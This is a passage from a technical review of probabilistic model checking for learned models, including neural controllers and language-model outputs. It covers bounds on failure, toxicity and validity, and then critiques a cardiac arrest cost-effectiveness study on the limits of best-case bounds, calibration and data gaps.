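3. Repeat this for the new regions until the time limit. For wear between 0.5 and 0.8, p is at most 0.50, and a second hard step leads to wear between 0.9 and 1.2.
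4. Count a region as failed if any part of it has failed, and compute the highest failure probability that the limits allow. Here it is 0.74 · 0.50 = 0.370.
5. If the bound is too high, split the region and start again.

| Starting wear | Highest p, first step | Highest p, second step | Bound on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.370, split |
| 0.25 to 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.267 |
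| 0.1 to 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.370, split |
| 0.1 to 0.175 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0, since wear stays below 1 |
| 0.175 to 0.25 | 0.695 | 0.455 | 0.316 |

The bound of 0.370 uses the value of p at a starting wear of 0.1, from which the machine can't fail within two steps. Two rounds of splitting lower the bound to 0.316.

A region can also contain parts in which the network behaves differently. The abstract model then includes a choice between these parts, and the model checker picks the worst one. A model with both choices and probability ranges is an interval Markov decision process. The iteration for interval chains can solve it if it also takes the worst choice in each state. The 2022 method computes the probability ranges with mixed-integer linear programs.

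Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had started with an easier case in a tool called MOSAIC. The network picks a single action in each state, and the randomness comes from faults with known probabilities. In the tests, a fault made the chosen action run twice with probability 0.2. MOSAIC therefore only needs to find which action the network picks in each part of a region. It adds a layer whose output is negative exactly where the network picks a given action, and bounds that output over the region. The network picks the action everywhere in the region if both bounds are negative, and nowhere if both are positive. Otherwise MOSAIC splits the region in half and checks each half.

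The tests used two standard control problems, each with a network of three layers of 64 units:

| Problem | State | Steps covered | Regions in the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Angle and speed | 7 | up to 160,000, then 225,000 after refinement | about 50 minutes |
| Pole on a moving cart | Position, angle and their speeds | 7 | up to 75,000 | about 30 minutes |

MOSAIC returns a map of upper bounds over the starting states. The bound was zero for some of the pendulum's starting states, and 50 rounds of refinement enlarged that set. Seven steps is short, though, compared with the training episodes, which ran for up to 1,000 steps.

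A single bilinear program in Maaz and Chan's style would be much larger, because it would need a copy of the network for every situation the controller can face. With two possible outcomes per step, there can be up to 127 situations within seven steps, so the program could need 24,384 ReLU units, whereas Maaz and Chan's method often timed out with 120.

Training can remove the need to bound a network's output over a region, which is laborious. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the continuous states into finitely many cells before training and trains the network on the cells instead of the exact states. One run of the network then gives the action probabilities for every state in a cell. Reusing the cells also keeps the model smaller. The paper reports tighter upper bounds over longer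 periods than the best earlier method. Engineers can't apply the method to a finished policy, because the policy has to learn on the cells from the start.

All these controller methods give upper bounds on failure but no lower bounds, so a high upper bound may mean that the policy is dangerous or only that the bound is loose. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, compute both bounds, with no limit on the number of steps. The network is deterministic, the environment is random, and the state variables are whole numbers. The method groups states into regions defined by linear conditions such as x + y ≤ 1, and adds conditions to rule out paths to failure that exist in the model but not in the real system.

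The method finished on 16 of 32 problems within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. For a network with two layers of 64 units that stacks four blocks, it bounded the failure probability between 0.17 and 0.19 after about two hours. On all four transport problems, it ran out of time or memory with the range only narrowed to between 0.1 and 1. Vinzent and colleagues also wrote the networks into the input languages of five general model checkers, including PRISM and Storm. Storm solved one problem, and the other four checkers solved none.

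### Text generation as a chain

A text-generating model reads a text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word, part of a word or symbol). Sampling draws the next token from these probabilities, while greedy decoding always takes the most likely one. The probabilities depend on the whole text so far, called the prefix, so each state of the chain has to be an entire prefix.

Each step makes the prefix longer, so the chain never returns to a state and forms a tree. A model checker can compute reachability exactly in a single pass from the leaves to the root. But the tree can be too large for this, with about 3 · 10³⁴ paths for only 53 tokens and 20 steps.

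Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, keep only the most likely tokens at each step and send the remaining probability to an end state. In one test, they asked how likely the language model Mistral-7B is to continue "The player won because" with words that lean male. They looked five tokens ahead and, at each step, kept the most likely tokens up to a total probability of 80%, with a maximum of 15 tokens. The chain had 255,085 states and took over 13 hours to build and check. The computed probability was 0.0365. Even if the kept tokens total 80% at every step, only 33% of the probability is sure to remain after five steps, so the true value could be much higher.

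In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) keep track of what the smaller tree leaves out by sending it to sinks. Their method sends a token to a "low probability" sink if its own probability is below 0.5%, and also diverts any path whose total probability falls below 0.0001. A path that breaks the output grammar goes to an "invalid" sink, and one unfinished after 20 tokens goes to a "truncated" sink. The kept branches retain their original probabilities.

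If only complete outputs can meet a requirement, the true probability of meeting it is at least the total probability of the kept outputs that do. It is at most that total plus the probability in the low-probability and truncated sinks, since every path diverted to them might have met the requirement. The upper bound excludes the invalid sink because no continuation can make an invalid prefix valid.

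Suppose a model plans two manufacturing operations. The first is casting (probability 0.90), milling (0.07) or grinding (0.03). After casting, the second is drilling (0.86), casting (0.10) or grinding (0.04). After milling, it is drilling (0.60), casting (0.38) or grinding (0.02). The plan must start with casting and use it only once. To keep the tree small, we divert every token with probability below 5%.

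| Plan | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cast, drill | 0.774 | kept, correct |
| Cast, cast | 0.090 | kept, wrong |
| Cast, grind | 0.036 | diverted |
| Mill, drill | 0.042 | kept, wrong |
| Mill, cast | 0.0266 | kept, wrong |
| Mill, grind | 0.0014 | diverted |
| Grind, then anything | 0.030 | diverted |

The sink receives probability 0.0674, so the probability of a correct plan is between 0.774 and 0.841. The true value is 0.810, because the diverted plan "cast, grind" is also correct. Spieker and colleagues tighten the range by restoring the most probable diverted branches. Restoring "cast, grind" first raises the lower bound to 0.810.

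The kept paths alone underestimate the probability of a violation. Even if none of them breaks the rule, the model can still break it with any probability up to the probability in the sink.

### A planner with perfect test accuracy

Spieker and colleagues applied the method to an existing model that plans how to manufacture a part. The model is a small GPT-2, an early type of language model, with four layers and 53 tokens. Each part is described by six features, such as geometry, surface finish and batch size, which can be combined to give 7,840 different parts. The model's developers released eight versions, trained on 1% to 70% of these parts. The versions trained on at least 15% plan every test part correctly.

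Spieker and colleagues built one chain for every test part of every version, 37,554 chains, and ran seven queries on each, for 262,878 checks in total. One rule, taken from manufacturing practice, requires a plan to start with exactly one shape-giving operation, continue with any drilling or similar work, and end with any finishing steps.

| Share of parts used for training | Test accuracy | Parts checked | Mean probability in the sink | Parts with a proven 90% chance of a correctly ordered plan |
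|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 6,586 | 0.863 | 0% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 5,880 | 0.155 | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 5,488 | 0.093 | 57.6% |
| 30% | 100% | 4,312 | 0.051 | 97.1% |
| 70% | 100% | 1,176 | 0.026 | 100% |

The version trained on 15% of the parts has perfect test accuracy, but it puts over 9% of its probability on continuations that greedy decoding never selects. The test uses greedy decoding, so test accuracy doesn't measure this. The sink can contain correct plans, and their number can't be determined from the chain, so the 9% isn't an error rate.

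In the versions trained on 10% or more of the parts, no kept path broke the ordering rule. For the 15% version, the violation probability could still be as high as 9.3% on average. The method searches for the most probable path that breaks the rule. In the version trained on 1% of the parts, it found such a path for one part, a plan that starts with grinding and has a probability of 0.0035.

Lowering the thresholds shrinks the sink only a little. For the 70% version, Spieker and colleagues cut the token threshold from 0.5% to 0.01%, and the sink's probability fell from 2.5% to 1.9%. The remaining 1.9% is spread over many very unlikely tokens.

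Each chain also describes only one sampling temperature, which controls how often unlikely tokens appear. For the 30% and 70% versions, at least 97% of parts kept the proven 90% chance at temperatures up to the standard 1.0, but this share dropped sharply at 1.3.

### Larger models

With a larger vocabulary, the sink can hold most of the probability. Spieker and colleagues also tested a model that writes chemical formulas as text, with 87 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. They built one chain for each of 200 short prompts. The chains averaged 13,150 states and took about nine minutes each to build and check. A chemistry program then tested whether each complete formula describes a possible molecule.

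For 90 prompts, the tree kept at least one valid formula. On average across these prompts, complete formulas together had a probability of 0.248 and valid ones 0.084, so about two thirds of the completed probability went to impossible molecules. But as much as 0.75 of the probability never reached a complete formula in the tree, so the upper bound on validity could be as high as 0.84. For the other 110 prompts, the tree contained no valid formula, but the model may still generate one.

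Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compute the same kind of two-sided bound for language models with 4 to 70 billion parameters in *BEAVER*. Their program always extends the most probable unfinished prefix. They prove that no other order needs fewer runs of the network to settle every prefix above a given probability. The bounds are valid whenever the program stops, because the upper bound includes the probability of all unfinished prefixes.

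The experiments tested whether models leak email addresses, write insecure code or produce toxic text, with responses of at most 16 or 32 tokens. Code and toxicity prompts took about two minutes each. For Qwen3-4B, the lower and upper bounds on the probability of a non-toxic response averaged 0.684 and 0.908. Adding up the probabilities of randomly drawn responses gave 0.654 and 0.997 with the same budget, partly because drawing the same response again does not tighten the bounds. The tree search in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives only a lower bound on the probability of harm, so it can prove that a prompt is unsafe but not that it is safe.

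### Listing inputs or optimising over them

In these text studies, the input is fixed in advance, every probability in the tree is known, and only the contents of the sinks are uncertain. To find the worst case over a set of inputs, a program checks each input separately and takes the largest upper bound. Maaz and Chan treat the input x as a variable, so a single proof covers a set of inputs without listing each one.

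Listing every member works if the set is finite and small enough. Each chain for the manufacturing planner takes less than a second, so checking all 7,840 parts would take at most about two hours per version. Spieker and colleagues checked only the test parts. The 100% result for the 70% version therefore covers 1,176 parts and does not guarantee anything about the other 6,664.

Some of Maaz and Chan's problems would also be small enough to solve by checking every possible input. For example, a health model that takes a patient's age in whole years from 0 to 100, sex and five yes-or-no features would have 6,464 possible inputs, and solving that many small chains is quick. This method needs no bilinear program and works with any learned model that a computer can run.

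Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the list of inputs. At one second per chain, checking them all takes 12 days with 20 such features and 34 years with 30. If a feature is continuous, such as the machine's load, the inputs cannot all be listed. An optimiser needs no list because it discards whole ranges of inputs at once.

There are also too many prompts to list, since 2,700 tokens already allow about 5 · 10¹³ four-token prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore draw prompts at random and bound the share of risky prompts, those on which the model breaks the rule with probability above 10%. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in the email test were risky for each of the five models. The bound for each drawn prompt is certain, so the uncertainty comes only from sampling the prompts.

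Optimising over the prompt would require a program with the prompt's tokens as variables and a copy of the network for every prefix in the tree. Language models also multiply variables inside their attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. Mixed-integer linear constraints can't express such products exactly.

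## The cardiac arrest study and what a bound leaves out

Maaz and Chan apply their method to one real problem: patients whose hearts stop outside a hospital. A decision tree trained on patient records predicts each patient's condition at discharge, and a Markov chain models the years that follow.

The data come from an earlier study in which Maaz and other colleagues evaluated drones that deliver defibrillators. According to Unmanned Airspace's *New study shows drone delivery of defibrillators to be life-saving and cost-effective*, the study covered 22,017 cardiac arrests in Ontario, Canada, over ten years and compared 964 possible drone networks. With standard care, 1,855 patients (8.4%) survived to leave hospital. All 964 networks were cost-effective. *Drone-delivered automated external defibrillators in prehospital emergency care*, a 2026 review, reports an estimated cost of $20,912 per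 quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by its quality.

### Twenty values and a tree

The chain uses the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (perfect health) to 6 (death). It has 20 states:

- seven for discharge, one for each score from 0 to 6
- six for the first year after discharge, with scores 0 to 5
- six for later years, with scores 0 to 5
- death

A survivor moves from discharge to the first year and then to the later years, keeping the same score until death. The tree predicts the score at discharge from the patient's age and sex, features of the arrest and the time to defibrillation.

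The reward is the net monetary benefit, which converts health into money and subtracts the cost:

net monetary benefit = (value placed on one QALY) × QALYs − cost.

Suppose a health system values a QALY at $50,000. A year at quality 0.8 that costs $10,000 in care then has a net benefit of $30,000. If the patient dies with probability 5% each year and λ is 0.97, the total is 30,000/(1 − 0.97 · 0.95), or about $382,000. The total can also be negative. For a severely disabled patient with quality 0.3, yearly costs of $40,000 and a 20% yearly risk of death, it is about −$112,000.

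In Maaz and Chan's chain, P and r are fixed numbers from the medical literature, so the 20 values in v are constants. The tree affects only the starting distribution π, which is the same for every patient in a leaf. The highest net benefit in a subgroup is therefore the highest π·v among the leaves that its members can reach. Two leaves with invented numbers show the calculation:

| Leaf | Good recovery | Severe disability | Death | Net benefit |
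|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | $103,000 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.73 | $69,000 |

Even a tree of depth 8 has at most 256 leaves, so a short loop could replace the optimiser. The study shows that markovml can rebuild a published health model and restrict it to a subgroup, but doesn't test the bilinear method, because v is constant.

Fixing P also means that two patients with the same score at discharge have the same yearly risk of death, even if one is 30 and the other 85. Making that risk depend on the patient's age at the arrest would be more realistic and would make the problem truly bilinear.

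### Best cases and averages

Maaz and Chan found that the best-case net benefit is about 50% higher for men than for women. They attribute this to lower mortality among men, and cite a review that found at least 50% higher mortality among women after a cardiac arrest.

The two figures measure different things. Leaf A's net benefit is about 50% higher than leaf B's, but the risk of death is only 22% higher in leaf B than in leaf A. The review's figure presumably refers to odds, because a death rate 50% higher would exceed 100% in a population like Ontario's, where more than 90% of patients die.

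More importantly, *Association between sex and survival after out‐of‐hospital cardiac arrest* (Bijman, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2023) compares average patients, while the optimiser compares the most favourable patients it can find. The review combined 26 studies and found that the odds of survival were 1.42 times as high for men as for women. After adjustment for factors such as age, heart rhythm and whether anyone witnessed the arrest, the ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.84 to 1.03), which shows no clear difference, although the studies varied widely.

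Part of the average gap comes from the circumstances of the arrest. In Lei, Hu and colleagues' *Sex differences in survival after out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (2020), the women were older than the men (69.7 years against 65.4), and their arrests were less often witnessed. An optimiser can choose a young patient with a witness for either sex, so these differences shouldn't affect the best cases. The adjusted estimate is the closer comparison, and it doesn't support a 50% gap.

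The gap must come from a split on sex. If the path to the men's best leaf had no such split, a woman with the same other features would reach that leaf too, and the women's maximum would be at least as high. The split may reflect a real difference between patients or noise in a small leaf.

Taking a maximum favours noisy leaves. Suppose a tree has 30 leaves with 50 patients each, and the true chance of survival is 20% in all of them. The share of survivors varies by chance, and the highest of the 30 shares averages about 32%. The optimiser would correctly report the leaf with the highest prediction, but that prediction would be more than one and a half times the true chance.

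### Simulating patients instead

The original drone study used a microsimulation, the usual way health economists simulate patients. It follows one patient at a time, using random numbers to choose the patient's state in each year, and adds up costs and QALYs until death. Averaging over many simulated patients gives the expected cost and benefit for the group.

That average depends on how common each kind of patient is. Suppose one fleet has 90% of its machines at full load and 10% at the worst load, 0.396, while another has the shares reversed. The average failure probability is 0.276 in the first and 0.351 in the second, but the maximum is 0.360 in both. A manager budgeting for repairs needs the average, and a regulator who must protect every customer needs the maximum.

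Maaz and Chan point out that their analysis needs only the trained model, not patient data or simulated representative patients. This is useful when privacy rules prevent sharing the data, as they did in this study. But the analysis can't compute an average over patients without information on how common each kind of patient is.

Microsimulation also adds random error. With 10,000 simulated machines at a load of 0.5, the estimated failure probability is typically within 0.01 of the true value of 0.357. If every patient follows a Markov chain with known probabilities, solving the linear system gives each patient's expected result without this error. For the cardiac arrest model, the solution is one weighted sum for each of the 22,017 patients.

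Simulation is still needed for other questions, such as how much costs vary between patients, and for models in which risks depend on a patient's history. The two methods can also check each other. If the exact expected value for any simulated patient in X is above the proven bound, one of the programs has an error.

### Errors in the predictions

Both methods treat the learned probabilities as correct. The maximum of 0.360 for the machine depends on the formulas a = 0.1 + 0.3x and b = 0.3 − 0.2x, so it may not hold for real machines.

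If we know how large the errors can be, the program can include them. For errors of up to 0.02, inequalities replace the two equations:

- 0.08 + 0.3x ≤ a ≤ 0.12 + 0.3x
- 0.28 − 0.2x ≤ b ≤ 0.32 − 0.2x

The solver then searches over the load and both errors. The failure probability rises with a and with b, so the maximum has both errors at their upper limits and the minimum has both at their lower limits:

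| Largest error in a and b | Smallest failure probability | Largest failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.267 | 0.360 |
| 0.01 | 0.247 | 0.373 |
| 0.02 | 0.226 | 0.385 |
| 0.05 | 0.156 | 0.419 |

An error of 0.02 makes the range 70% wider. The limit of 0.40 still holds with that error, but not with an error of 0.05. The effect is stronger at the lower end of the range because the minimum is at full load, where the model predicts a failure risk of only 0.1 for a Worn machine, so an error of 0.02 changes that risk by a fifth.

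The number 0.02 is hard to justify. A test set shows the average error, but the program needs a limit that holds at every input in X.

Good calibration doesn't provide such a limit. A model is calibrated if, for example, events it predicts with probability 0.2 happen about 20% of the time. Suppose two types of Worn machine are equally common in the data, one failing with probability 0.1 per step and the other with 0.3, and the model can't distinguish them. If it predicts 0.2 for both, it is perfectly calibrated. At a load of 0.5, the chain gives a failure probability of 0.357, while the true values for the two types are 0.238 and 0.429. The second type exceeds the limit of 0.40 even though the proof for the model is correct.

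### Inputs with little or no data

The optimiser searches all of X, including parts where the model had little training data. Suppose the engineers trained the machine's model only on loads up to 0.5. At higher loads, the straight line for b keeps falling, but the real risk might stay at 0.2. The failure probability at full load would then be 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.400, not 0.267, and the true worst load would be outside the training data.

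X may also contain combinations of features that don't occur together. If it allows any age and any location, it includes a 20-year-old who has a cardiac arrest in a nursing home. Such an input can make the range too wide, and it may be the reported best or worst case. The user should therefore check whether the witness is a patient who could exist. Constraints on X can remove impossible patients, but the guarantee then doesn't cover any patient they exclude.

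A decision tree can hide missing data. If a path contains no split on sex, women can reach its leaf even if all the training patients in that leaf were men. Counting how many training patients in the witness's leaf belong to the subgroup would reveal this.

Even plentiful data may not show what happens when someone changes an input. In the machine's model, a Worn machine is less likely to fail at high load, possibly because operators only run well-maintained machines hard. If so, the bound describes the machines that operators chose to run at each load, and doesn't predict what would happen if they raised the load on a neglected one. The same issue arises in the drone study, because a drone changes the time to defibrillation.

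### When the past matters

A Markov chain also assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. Suppose a Worn machine fails with probability 0.1 in its first step as Worn and 0.3 in each later step, and retires with probability 0.2 in every step. It eventually fails with probability 0.1 + 0.7 · 0.6 = 0.52. Pooling all the steps gives an average failure risk of 0.217 per step, and a chain with that risk also has an eventual failure probability of 0.52.

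The chain gets the timing wrong, however. It puts the risk of failure in the first Worn step at 0.217, more than twice the true value. The discounted reward of a Worn machine is less affected, at 1.05 in the chain and 1.07 in reality. An error that would make a warranty calculation useless can therefore have little effect on long-run probabilities.

The usual remedy is to add states. Maaz and Chan's chain separates the first year after discharge from later years, so the risk of death can differ between them. But the chain has no transitions between scores, so survivors can't recover or decline.

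### Putting statistical error into the bound

Maaz and Chan cite Goh, Bayati and colleagues, who in 2018 developed a value iteration algorithm for Markov chains with uncertain transition probabilities and applied it to cost-effectiveness analyses of medical innovations. The same kind of repeated update also solves interval chains. Maaz and Chan instead let the features vary and take the learned model as given.

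Polgreen, Wijesuriya and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Bayesian verification of parametric Markov chains*, compute the probability, given the data, that a system meets its limit. A model checker finds all parameter values for which the limit holds. Bayesian inference then turns the observed transitions into a probability distribution over the parameters. The result is the total probability of the acceptable values under that distribution.

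For a machine at a load of 0.5, where a is known to be 0.25, the limit of 0.40 holds if b is at most 0.2545. Suppose 20 of 100 recorded steps from Worn ended in failure. If every value of b was equally likely beforehand and each step is counted only as a failure or not, the probability that the limit holds is about 0.88. The estimate b = 0.2 alone would suggest that the machine meets the limit comfortably.

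Another approach replaces each unknown probability with a confidence interval and solves the interval model. The resulting bound holds with a chosen confidence. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Simão and colleagues, 2022) updates such intervals as new data arrive, which also lets the model adapt to a changing environment. However, separate intervals lose the relationships between probabilities, as in any interval chain.

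Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, keep part of these relationships. Their method requires known formulas with unknown parameters, and works as follows:

1. Pool the data from all transitions with the same formula, and compute a confidence interval for each formula.
2. Turn each interval into constraints on the parameters.
3. Keep only the parameter values that satisfy all the constraints.
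4. Use this region to compute narrower intervals for every transition, and solve the model with them.

A regression fits this description if we treat its coefficients as the unknown parameters. Suppose the machine's a is a linear function of load with unknown coefficients. If the data put a between 0.07 and 0.13 at zero load and between 0.35 and 0.45 at full load, then a must lie between 0.21 and 0.29 at a load of 0.5, even if no machine has ever run at that load.

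The method can also give evidence that a formula is wrong. If data at a load of 0.5 gave an interval from 0.31 to 0.40, no straight line could pass through all three intervals, and the region would be empty. Schnitzer and colleagues show that this happens with probability at most δ if the formula is right, where 1 − δ is the overall confidence. A wrong formula can still leave a region that isn't empty, especially with few data.

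Finding the worst case with the same parameter values in every state is NP-hard in general, so the method, like parameter lifting, accepts wider bounds and lets each state use its own values. Schnitzer and colleagues built the method into PRISM and tested it on data from 100,000 simulated runs, with an overall confidence of 99.9%. The table shows the bounds on the value of the policy that is optimal in the true model, which is a probability in the first three rows and an expected reward in the others:

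| Problem | States | Separate intervals | Intervals from shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 294,458 | 0.628 to 0.920 | 0.754 to 0.850 |
| Mars Rover, smallest | 191,868 | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| Mars Rover, largest | 1,749,083 | 0 to 0.877 | 0.599 to 0.635 |
| Betting Game | 13,500 | 14.4 to 65.3 | 25.8 to 28.7 |
| Engagement | 1,994 | 38.4 to 49.3 | 39.8 to 45.0 |

In the Mars Rover problem, a controller sends commands over two unreliable satellite channels. The chance of success at each position is a known weighted sum of the two channels' unknown reliabilities, so data from one position help narrow the probabilities at all the others. For the smallest version, the shared parameters raised the total time only from 92 to 115 seconds. But on a problem with 185,209 different formulas, computing the narrower intervals exceeded the two-hour limit. A tighter version of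 the method, which keeps the relationships within each state's row, timed out on all three Mars Rover problems.

These confidence levels concern the data, unlike those of the methods that sample random inputs from X. If the formulas are right and the recorded transitions are independent, the bound holds for the true system with 99.9% confidence.

Maaz and Chan's program could include the same kind of uncertainty, but it would then contain more products of unknowns. For example, if a = α₀ + α₁x and both coefficients can vary within a confidence region, α₁x is a product of two unknowns. This approach would be impractical for a neural network with thousands of weights.

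A decision tree is easier, because each leaf's probabilities are shares of its training patients. Suppose the best of 30 leaves has 16 survivors among 50 patients, or 32%. On its own, this share has a 95% confidence interval from about 20% to 47%. To be 95% confident in all 30 leaves at once, we can divide the 5% among them, as Schnitzer and colleagues do with their formulas. This widens the interval to about 14% to 56%. The intervals must come from patients whose data were not used to choose the tree's splits. In the cardiac arrest model v is fixed, so the sorting rule for interval chains would then find the highest net benefit that each leaf's intervals allow.
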